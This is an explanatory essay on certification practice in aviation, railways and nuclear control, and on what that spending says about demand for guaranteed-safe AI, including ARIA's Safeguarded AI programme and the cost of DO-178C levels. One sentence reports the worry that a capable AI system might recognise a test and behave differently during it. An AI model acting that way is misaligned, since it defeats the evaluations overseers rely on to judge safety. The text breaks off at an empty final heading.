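# What certification spending in avionics, railways and nuclear control shows about demand for guaranteed-safe AI

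## The standards, the integrity levels and the claim about AI

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people. It helps fly airliners, sets railway signals and can shut down nuclear reactors. Companies that make this software pay for assurance as well as for writing the code. Assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough, and also the work and evidence that produce that confidence. Much of the evidence goes to an authority or an independent body for certification, which is the formal acceptance that a product meets a standard or rule. The worse a failure could be, the more evidence the company has to produce and the more assurance costs.

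Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to carry comparable or stronger guarantees. They use the term guaranteed-safe AI for AI deployed with a checkable, quantitative guarantee of its safety. They expect to find users in sectors that need high trust, and industries that already pay heavily for assurance seem the obvious place to start. Whether the existing spending shows that buyers would pay for such AI depends on why companies spend, and their accounts look the same whatever the reason. A railway or an airline might value the added safety enough to pay for it even if free to refuse, and the most it would pay on those terms is its willingness to pay. Or a company might pay only because it could not otherwise sell or operate the product, in which case the money is compliance spending.

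### How a hazard analysis sets the level

Engineers grade safety-critical software by how bad its failure would be. The grade, generally called an integrity level, determines how much rigour the developers must show. It depends on what the software does in a particular product, so the same code may need a higher grade in one machine than in another.

In civil aviation the main document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011 (the European edition is numbered ED-12C). Safety engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or misbehaved, and place the worst outcome in one of five classes. The class determines the software's level. Software for a flight control computer is typically Level A, because its failure could destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation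 of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
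| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show with evidence, for example that the finished code complies with the written requirements. If an objective requires independence, someone other than the person who wrote the work must check it.

The counts alone don't show what the stricter levels add. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, sorts the objectives by their role in an argument for safety. (It counts 63 objectives at Level C, one more than the table.) Some concern the software itself; if the code does not comply with its requirements, for example, the software is wrong. Others concern only how much reason there is to believe that the software is correct. A program can be correct even if its tests never ran every statement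 in it, but running every statement gives a tester better grounds for believing so. Level A has 45 more objectives than Level D. In Holloway's preliminary sorting, most of these (26) add confidence, 13 concern the software and its requirements directly, and 6 set the context.

Railways and process plants use safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. The levels come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers estimate how often a piece of hazardous equipment, such as a chemical reactor, would go dangerously wrong without added safety functions, and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. They then add safety functions to close the gap, and the size of the gap determines the required SIL.

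| Level | Function called on once a year or less: probability that it fails when needed | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a reactor would overpressurise once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. An emergency shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in the SIL 3 band. The two columns are consistent because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so a function that has one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10⁴ allows about one accident in 10⁸ hours.

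The European railway standards derive from IEC 61508 but keep only the hourly column of its table. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide written with engineers from several railway companies, describes how a SIL is usually chosen. Engineers first set a limit on accidents that meets the legal or other criteria for acceptable risk. From that limit they derive a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of situations that could cause harm, and look up the corresponding SIL. The guide warns against using the table in reverse to get a failure rate from a SIL.

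Abbott Risk Consulting observes that most industries outside the railways would redesign or abandon a process so dangerous that it needed a protection system at SIL 4, the top grade. Railways often do not have that option, because the signalling system both controls the trains and protects them.

### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

Hardware parts break and wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. They combine the rates in a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures could lead to a hazard, and compare the result with the target. Software fails instead because of mistakes in its specification or code, and it fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call such failures systematic, and EN 50128, the railway software standard that the guide covers, contains no method for estimating their probability.

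Testing cannot easily supply the missing number. If dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/λ failure-free hours. Abbott Risk Consulting's guide likewise advises claiming an average time between hazardous failures of no more than a third of the failure-free record. For the looser end of SIL 2, one failure in a million hours, that takes about 340 years of operation, or three and a half years for a fleet of 100 units. For one failure in 10⁹ hours, it takes some 340,000 years. The guide rounds this up to 10¹⁰ hours, or about a million years, and concludes that service records and test data can rarely support a claim better than SIL 2.

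The standards fill the gap with rules about method. Even SIL 1 requires a quality system, documented and repeatable development, thorough testing and independent assessment. For higher levels, the railway standards list further techniques and mark each as recommended, highly recommended or mandatory. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify leaving it out. For a train door interlock, which must stop the train from moving while a door is open, engineers provide two kinds of evidence. They use a fault tree to show that random hardware failures occur no more than once in 10⁹ operating hours. For the software, they show that competent people developed it with suitable techniques from the SIL 4 list.

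A software SIL therefore describes the effort put into a product rather than how safely the product performs. Abbott Risk Consulting says that a SIL 2 system may perform as well as one would expect of SIL 4, and that "unfortunately and dangerously" the reverse can also happen. Some railway projects have nevertheless used the highest failure rate in a SIL's band as the software's failure rate in their calculations. The guide treats this as reasonable if test results back it up, although EN 50128 does not support it.

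Aviation follows the same division. Its best-known target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a general objective of less than one accident from all systems together in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. DO-178C sets no such number for software. On Holloway's reading, its logic is that software will not contribute to unsafe conditions if a separate safety process has got the requirements right and the software correctly implements them.

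Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, later wrote out this reasoning in full for the US aviation regulator. In many places they could find no reason stated in DO-178C or its supporting documents why a set of objectives should be enough for a given level. The grades rest on engineering judgement and long use, and nobody has derived them from a measured relation between the methods used and the failures that occur.

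### What the law requires

None of these documents is itself a law, but they differ in how easily a company can do without them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which presents the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. The circular is not mandatory, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects and should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers the safety of aircraft systems as a whole, has the same status.

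*AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) counterpart to the FAA's circular on DO-178C, lets a company use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. An aircraft maker therefore cannot use a different method to meet a lower standard of safety. Since the severity of a failure determines the required level, the maker can lower that level only by designing the aircraft so that less depends on the software.

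On the railways, EN 50716:2023 has replaced EN 50128 as the software standard. It is used alongside EN 50126, which covers the whole life of a railway system, and EN 50129, which covers the safety of electronic signalling systems. Suppliers must follow such standards when a regulation, an approval body or a contract requires them. IEC 61508 is a voluntary base standard. It has influence mostly through the standards industries have built on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, and through customers who ask for a certificate.

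Nuclear plants are governed mainly by national nuclear regulators and nuclear-specific standards. IEC 61513 sets requirements for instrumentation and control systems important to safety, and IEC 60880 covers the software in the most critical of them. IEC 61508 is used largely for components. A manufacturer may have had a sensor or controller certified to it for chemical plants, and a nuclear buyer can then use the certificate as part of its own evidence. A SIL certificate on a part inside a nuclear plant is weak evidence of what the nuclear industry would choose to buy, because the manufacturer may have paid for the certification with other customers in mind.

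### What guaranteed-safe AI would add

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, overstate what could happen. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, ideally based on risk criteria settled by collective deliberation. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

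For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe the power stations, the lines and the swings in demand. The specification might cap the probability of a blackout in any year. The verifier would then have to show that the AI keeps the probability under that cap in every condition the model allows.

The guarantee can vary in strength. The strongest form is a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. A weaker form is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. An even weaker form is an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value with more computing time.

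Dalrymple and colleagues think ordinary testing falls short of this because it relies on the future resembling the test. They accept that tests can support a modest claim, such as that a driverless car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. Even that is generous by the arithmetic above, since a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. They worry more that conditions will change after deployment, or that a capable AI system will recognise a test and behave differently during it.

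Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that because aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already undergo rigorous certification, AI systems that could do as much harm should face standards at least as strict. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme, aims for quantitative guarantees "in the way we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation".

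The comparison suits the hardware in those industries better than the software. A company that certifies software to Level A or SIL 4 shows that its developers used demanding methods and that assessors examined the evidence, but it does not get a limit on the probability that the software will do harm. A guaranteed-safe AI system would provide that limit, so even a buyer who spends freely on DO-178C is buying a different product. The nearest thing on the market is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, checked by machine where possible, to show that a design or program satisfies a written specification. DO-178C has a supplement, DO-333, for developers who want to use formal verification.

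Certified software and guaranteed-safe AI both depend on work done elsewhere. DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply the right requirements, and a guarantee for an AI system holds only as far as its world model and specification are right. Engineers have decades of practice in writing requirements for aircraft functions, but the equivalent task for an AI system operating in the open world is a research problem.

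### The demand argument

The British programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, which backed it with £59 million. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, also led the work on the definition above. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan for researchers to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that checks whether an autonomous AI agent will stay within agreed limits and lets the agent operate only if it will.

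Dalrymple expected three objections. One is that nobody can formally define what safety means in the real world, and another is that AI with a proof of safety would be too expensive to train. The third, about demand, is that no one would really use such systems even if they existed, because the economy would adopt only "mainstream AI", meaning AI without guarantees.

The reply concerns sectors that have not adopted mainstream AI. One of Dalrymple's criteria for a first application is a need for high trust, meaning that the work is critical to safety or to the organisation's mission and that AI faces serious barriers there because it is not reliable enough. In such a sector, a guaranteed system competes with the way people do the job today, not with a cheaper unguaranteed system, which the buyer will not use anyway. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, running mobile phone networks,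 medical devices, clinical trials and autopilots. Each application should address a problem whose solution could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. On this argument, one organisation that kept a guaranteed system in production use would show that the barriers to adoption can fall.

The argument is plausible, but it infers demand for safety guarantees from a barrier to adopting AI. A grid operator may hold back from AI because it fears a blackout, because its regulator would object, or because its existing software works well enough. A safety guarantee would help with the fear, but it would help with the regulator only if the regulator accepted that kind of evidence, and it would do nothing for an operator who sees no need to change. Dalrymple offers no prices or purchasing records that would distinguish these cases.

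Early customers also matter to the wider strategy. Dalrymple hoped that rival AI developers, or rival states, would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the acute danger had passed. For that to be rational, the restricted period should last less than 15 years, and guaranteed systems should earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in that time. Dalrymple estimated that the perception at the time was 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme could shift it to 13 years and 6%.

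The model behind these figures shows how much depends on early demand. It discounts future value at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time. Suppose guaranteed systems earn a fraction *a* of unconstrained value for *T* years, and the restriction costs nothing after that. The share of total value that the players keep is then

*a*(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*, where γ = 1/1.0533.

With Dalrymple's optimistic case of 10 years and 16.9%, the share is about 66%. It is about 49% at the limit of the stated conditions, 15 years and 5%, and would still be 46% with no early value over the same 15 years. In this model, shortening the restricted period raises the share far more than finding early customers does. The 5% threshold is low as a proportion, but it might not be a small sum of money, given how much value Dalrymple expects from unconstrained AI.

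Dalrymple treated demand as something the programme still had to demonstrate. After outside feedback, ARIA moved the first application projects from last to second in the funding order, so that teams close to potential users could learn what those users needed before other teams built the tools. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

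## Economic theory: when spending on safety reveals demand

Dalrymple's argument depends on there being buyers who want safety enough to pay for it. Companies' current spending on assurance cannot prove that such buyers exist, and a hypothetical example shows why.

A company makes a railway signalling controller. Developing it to the top integrity level would cost £6 million more than to the level below, and would cut the chance of a serious failure over the product's life by one percentage point, say from 2% to 1%. A failure would cost the company £100 million in repairs, compensation and lost orders. It would cost society as a whole, including the company, £1 billion.

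The extra work costs £6 million but is worth only £1 million to the company (1% of £100 million), so the company declines to do it. The same work is worth £10 million to society, so a government acting for everyone has good reason to require it. Once the government does, the company spends the £6 million as long as the product's profit before the extra assurance is at least £5 million, because the work saves the company the other £1 million. The spending therefore shows only that access to the market is worth at least the cost of compliance minus that saving.

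Compulsory spending depends on the cost of meeting the rule, whatever the safety is worth, so nobody could work out the £10 million from the £6 million. If a failure would cost society only £150 million, the extra work would be worth £1.5 million and the rule would waste £4.5 million, but the company would still spend £6 million. If assessors required 50% more paperwork, it would spend £9 million with no gain in safety.

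The customer's payments are no better evidence of demand. A railway may pay a price for the controller that covers the £6 million, but if every controller it could lawfully use has the same cost built in, it has no chance to turn down the extra assurance.

### Why buyers may pay too little for safety

The company's refusal is weak evidence too, because most of the people who would gain from a safer controller have no part in the decision. Suppose the £1 billion loss is divided as follows.

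| Who bears the loss | Loss in a failure | Value of a one-point cut in risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | £100m | £1m | £1m |
| The railway that buys the controller | £200m | £2m | £3m |
| Passengers | £500m | £5m | £8m |
| People who live beside the line | £200m | £2m | £10m |

If the railway could see that the better controller was safer, it would pay up to £2 million more for it. Adding the maker's gain brings the total to £3 million, which is still too little. If passengers could also see the difference and would pay for it in their fares, the total would reach £8 million and the sale would go ahead without any rule. The neighbours buy nothing from the railway, so the price does not reflect their £2 million. Liability law and insurance premiums can make the maker bear some of other people's losses, which brings the private and social figures closer together.

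*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at only 0.75, so they won't pay 1. At a lower price, the owners of the better remaining cars stop selling and the average quality falls again. No cars sell at any price, and someone who judged demand by sales would wrongly conclude that nobody wanted one.

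In the model, trade resumes if buyers can see the quality, or if sellers know as little about it as buyers do. The second case matters for software because, at the strictest levels, the maker cannot measure the failure rate either. But the maker does know how carefully its engineers worked, and a careless maker can keep that to itself and sell at the same price as a careful one.

Learning from a bad purchase, the usual remedy, also fails here. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts them with clothes, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and wine, which they can judge by drinking.

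Very reliable software is close to a pure credence good. An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 3 million flight hours in a decade. If a piece of its software fails dangerously once in 10 million hours on average, the airline has a 74% chance of getting through the decade without a dangerous failure. If the software is a hundred times safer, the chance is 99.7%. Most airlines would have a clean record with either product, so their experience would give them no reason to pay more for the safer one.

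The error can go the other way. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who worry, even after paying the bill, that the expert sold them treatment they did not need. Similarly, a buyer who cannot judge safety may pay for assurance that makes a system little safer.

### What a certifier can repair

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates as ways for good sellers to stand out. A brand works because disappointed customers can stop buying, but this punishment is slow when failures come decades apart. A guarantee shifts the loss to the seller, but a promise to cover £1 billion is worth little from a company that could not pay it.

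A certifier addresses the problem more directly by inspecting the work and reporting its grade, which lets a careful maker charge for its care. Akerlof observes that merchants who can identify and vouch for quality may earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. Private certifiers can therefore appear without a law requiring them, provided that customers value what the certificate describes. The certifier must also be credible. Akerlof gives the example of a school that does its pupils little good because employers do not trust its diplomas.

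For software, certification only partly solves the information problem. An assessor can find out how the developers worked, which a careless maker would hide, but the customer still has to believe that better methods make safer products. Certification also does not help the neighbours, whose problem was not a lack of information.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that uncertainty about risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, and that audits and certificates can help by narrowing the gap between what developers and customers know. Its examples include Zoom, which brought in outside security firms after its weaknesses drew scrutiny during the pandemic. The paper does not claim that markets alone can protect the public. It also notes that in military procurement, the cost of meeting strict requirements can keep new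 suppliers out. An established company may therefore welcome an expensive standard because it limits competition, rather than because it improves safety.

### When the state buys on the public's behalf

There is a good case for treating compulsory spending as a form of demand. Individual passengers and people living near a railway cannot choose its signalling system, but they can elect a government that insists on a safe one, and pay for it through fares, taxes and prices. On this view a safety rule is a joint purchase, and calling the spending "mere compliance" overlooks the people who wanted the rule. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly describes cost-benefit analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing risks, given its limited resources.

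To make that comparison, officials need a price for safety. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, the group would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The figure applies to small changes in risk and isn't meant to measure the worth of any particular person.

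The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million in 2012. If a safety system cuts the chance of an accident that would kill 100 people by one percentage point, it prevents one expected death. The department would count that as a benefit of $14.2 million, before adding the value of avoiding injuries and damage.

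The US Department of Transportation got the figure by averaging nine studies of how much more employers must pay workers to take riskier jobs, as its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains. Officials who want to know what the public would pay for safety thus look at people who were free to refuse, as the example above suggests.

The UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public projects, is a precedent for the opposite method. It bases the value of a tonne of carbon on the cost of meeting the country's legally binding emissions targets. That is reasonable for an official who has to take the targets as given, but it cannot show whether Parliament set them where the public would have wanted. Inferring the value of safety from the cost of a safety standard has the same limitation.

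The case for public demand is strongest where officials imposed a requirement because they estimated that its benefits exceeded its cost. The cost is then a lower limit on what they thought the safety was worth. Many requirements have no such history, including the sets of DO-178C objectives for which Holloway and Graydon found no stated rationale.

British law can deliberately require a company to spend more on safety than the measured benefit is worth. HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, tells its inspectors that a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. No formula defines "grossly". HSE's nuclear directorate started from rules of thumb under which costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times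 for high ones. At a factor of ten, the company in the example could have to spend its £6 million for a benefit of only £600,000. The spending would then no longer be a lower limit on the measured benefit, even if the public wants safety weighted this heavily and the courts have put that wish into law. HSE also says that a company may not use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards and good practice, so an established standard can stay in force without anyone comparing its costs with its benefits.

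Regulators can also keep issuing rules without putting a money value on their benefits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued emission limits for gas turbines and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its earlier figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. People presumably value clean air as much as before, and turbine owners still have to meet the limits, but the agency no longer compares the owners' costs with a dollar value for these health benefits.

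If railways and airlines want more safety than the rules require, a developer of guaranteed-safe AI can sell to them directly. If the demand comes from the public through regulation, the developer first has to convince a regulator to require the guarantee, or at least to accept it in place of existing evidence.

### Five tests

Private demand can be observed when a company or its customer can refuse the extra assurance and stay in business. Let *c* be the cost of the assurance and *w* the most that the maker and its customers would together pay for it. Under a mandate, the company spends *c* whatever *w* is. The spending is evidence about *w* when the rule is not yet in force, requires less assurance, does not apply, can be avoided or has been withdrawn. Each of these situations provides a test of private demand, but none measures public demand, for which official appraisals are better evidence.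 A company that refuses to pay *c* might also have been willing to pay a lower price.

**Adoption before a mandate.** When no rule requires assurance, a company buys it only if *w* is at least *c*. The maker in the example, whose *w* is £1 million, would not. Early adoption is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence if the company expected a rule and wanted to avoid redoing the work. A refusal is less informative about demand if no credible certifier existed at the time, because customers may have wanted safety but had no way to recognise it.

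**Purchases above the required level.** When a company needs only SIL 2 but pays for SIL 3, the extra spending is formally voluntary but may still be driven by requirements. Another customer's rules may have required SIL 3, and the company may have found one version cheaper to maintain than two. Or it may have feared that an assessor would raise the required level late in the project.

**Where certification is optional, a price premium can reveal demand for it.** Suppose a sensor sells for £1,000 uncertified and £1,200 certified. Buyers who choose the certified sensor value the certificate at £200 or more, and the others value it at less. The US Department of Transportation's cautions about studies of consumer purchases apply here too. People buy a bicycle helmet partly for style and comfort, and they may misjudge the risk it protects them from. A certified sensor may likewise be better built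 or come with better support. The buyer may also need the certificate to satisfy its own regulator, in which case the premium is compliance spending one step further down the supply chain.

**Efforts to escape a higher classification.** A company that gets its product into a lower grade saves *c* but gives up assurance it values at *w*, so it will pay up to *c* − *w* to do so. In the example that is £5 million. If the company spends £3 million on avoiding the top level, its *w* must be below £3 million. This is the only test that can set an upper limit on demand while the mandate is in force. The strength of the evidence depends on how the company seeks the lower grade. A redesign that makes the product rely less on the software may also make it safer, in which case the company has bought safety more cheaply. Arguing for a lower grade without reducing the hazard is much clearer evidence that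 the company values the assurance at less than it costs.

If a rule produced the spending, the spending should fall once the rule is relaxed. It may fall slowly, because a company that has already paid for a certificate and trained its staff can maintain both cheaply. New products provide better evidence, because their makers face the full cost again. If companies keep spending on those, it suggests that *w* is at least *c*, unless customers' contracts still require the old standard or the company expects the rule to return.

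## Effort and cost data from avionics software

Each of these tests needs an estimate of *c*, the cost of the extra assurance. Published estimates for aircraft software differ widely. In one set of industry figures, Level A code costs nearly four times as much as Level C code. A consultancy that works on certification projects says that most of the extra cost comes at the lower levels and that Level A costs barely more than Level B. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates compare different things.

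### What each level adds

*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, a paper by Hilderman from the consultancy AFuzion, describes Level D as almost entirely normal industry practice. Developers plan the work, control versions and test the program against its high-level requirements, which state what the software must do.

At Level C, developers must also test the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. For a low-altitude warning, the high-level requirement might be to alert the crew below a set height. The low-level requirements would specify how often to read the altimeter, how to recognise a faulty reading and exactly when to sound the alarm. Each needs its own tests, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

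Developers also keep traceability records, which link each test and piece of code to the requirement it serves, so that they can find everything a change affects. At Level D, the links need not reach the source code. Links are expensive to add late. Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, observe that if the links are poor, a company may find it easier to redevelop the software from scratch.

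Few objectives require independent checking at Level C, but many more do at Levels B and A. For each objective that requires it, the company pays a second person to understand the work well enough to find faults in it.

The last addition is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the program those tests never reached. An unreached part may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code does something no requirement calls for. Level C requires statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

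### MC/DC on a decision with three conditions

Suppose an aircraft may raise its spoilers, the panels that cut the wing's lift after landing, only if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning. In code, the decision is *armed and (weight or spin)*. If the decision is true, the next statement raises the spoilers.

Statement coverage needs one test, for example with all three conditions true. Decision coverage needs a second test in which the spoilers stay down, for example because the pilot has not armed them. If the programmer had typed *and* instead of *or*, the software would pass both tests but keep the spoilers down on a wet runway where the wheels slide without spinning.

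MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spin. The mistyped program fails tests 1 and 4. (An engineer who worked out the MC/DC tests from the mistyped code would choose a slightly different set, but that set would expose the mistake too.)

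Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination requires 2^*n*. For three conditions, that means at least four tests for MC/DC and eight for every combination. For 36 conditions, MC/DC requires at least 37 tests, while testing all 69 billion combinations would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) shows that decisions this long exist in aircraft software, using data from five Level A units on two aircraft models.

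They are rare, though. Of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in those five units, 81% had a single condition, and for these MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. The minimum number of tests, summed over all the expressions, is only about 20% higher for Level A than for Level B. This total excludes the labour of working out which tests to run, which can be considerable.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, measured the labour on about 6,000 lines of software that control how a scientific satellite points. They tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and wrote further tests to reach MC/DC. The MC/DC work took about 40% of the total testing time. It also found important errors that the first tests had missed, mostly because those tests had barely exercised the fault-handling code. If testing is half the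 cost of a project, the MC/DC work is a fifth of the total, and Level B would have required some of that work anyway.

### Lines of code per day

A 2009 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, estimated the cost of certifying future communications equipment. It gave ranges for how many lines of code an engineer completes in a working day, counting all the work that certification requires. The ranges are for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, which used the same levels.

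| Level | Lines per day | Days for 10,000 lines at the midpoint | Days across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 1,333 | 833–3,333 |
| B | 8–20 | 714 | 500–1,250 |
| C | 15–40 | 364 | 250–667 |
| D | 25–64 | 225 | 156–400 |

At the midpoints of the ranges, the cost multiplier for Level A is 1.9 over Level B, 3.7 over Level C and 5.9 over Level D. These multipliers are less exact than they look. Averaging days per line instead of lines per day raises the last two to 4.5 and 7.5. Neighbouring ranges also overlap, so a fast Level A engineer at 12 lines a day completes more than a slow Level B engineer at eight. The ranges for Levels A and C do not overlap, but Level A can take anywhere from 1.25 to 13 times as long as Level C, depending on which engineers one compares.

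The study presented the ranges as industry experience and also contained less pessimistic cost models, so the ranges are a rule of thumb. They have a serious weakness as an estimate of *c* because they do not separate the cost of assurance from the difficulty of writing the software. Level A software flies the aircraft, while a failure of Level D software would be an inconvenience, so flight control code would probably take longer to write even if nobody certified it.

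No newer figures have replaced these. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software-checking tool, uses the same rate of 3 to 12 lines a day for Level A software and converts it to about $100 a line. It estimates that full certification of a complex Level A system costs at least $25 million and takes at least five years. At that price per line, $25 million would pay for 250,000 lines.

Multipliers are much larger when the baseline is cheap software. *Certified Control* (Jackson et al., 2021) cites more than $1,000 a line for NASA flight software and $10 to $50 for conventional software, a ratio of 20 to 100 or more. Because this compares spacecraft software with everyday programs, it is weak evidence about DO-178C. Multipliers shrink when the baseline is more demanding. One embedded software specialist has found that good, experienced teams write up to 16 lines a day on dependable systems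 that aren't safety-critical. Compared with that rate, Level A takes only about twice as long, and Level D looks inexpensive.

### Why AFuzion's figures are lower

Hilderman's baseline is medium-quality financial or consumer software written by a company at level 2 or 3 of the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a five-level scale of how disciplined a company's development process is. Level D costs 15% more than this baseline, and Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Level B adds less than one might expect, because tests of the low-level requirements already cover 80–90% or more of the branches in the code. Level A costs barely more than Level B.

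The figures are not quite consistent. A 15% increase followed by a 35% increase makes a total increase of 55% (1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55), but Hilderman also says that DO-178C raises initial software costs by 25–40%. The figures would agree if the 35% were measured from ordinary software instead of from Level D, though that isn't how Hilderman describes it. AFuzion sells training and consultancy to companies that face certification, so it has a reason to present the cost as manageable. The numbers summarise its experience on more than 250 projects and are best treated as another rule of thumb.

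Dmitriev and colleagues, at two universities in Munich, use the same CMMI baseline but get a very different result. They say that the growth in expenses for Level C can exceed 150%, which would make the software at least two and a half times as expensive. If the original figure was 150% *of* the ordinary cost rather than 150% on top of it, it would nearly match AFuzion's 155%. That mistake is easy to make, but this explanation is only a guess.

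The gap between AFuzion's estimates and the Eurocontrol ranges is more important. AFuzion estimates what the same piece of software would cost at different levels, which is close to the *c* that matters for demand. The Eurocontrol ranges instead describe whatever software that companies happen to write at each level.

Lange's *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program*, which covers the equivalent standard for electronic hardware, lists team experience as the most significant cost factor, ahead of the design assurance level. Highly experienced teams can be several times more productive than beginners, so a consultancy's estimate for a well-run project and an industry range that includes first attempts could differ and both be right.

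Hilderman also leaves out redundant hardware. A Level A system has to be 100 times more reliable than a Level B system, and designers achieve most of that by installing duplicate equipment, which makes the product much more expensive. An aircraft maker that relies on a function for safety has to pay for the duplicates too. The lines-a-day ranges don't include hardware prices either, so redundancy can explain the gap only indirectly. It may slow Level A engineers down, because software that must reconcile the outputs of several computers is harder to write.

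### Records from one Level A project

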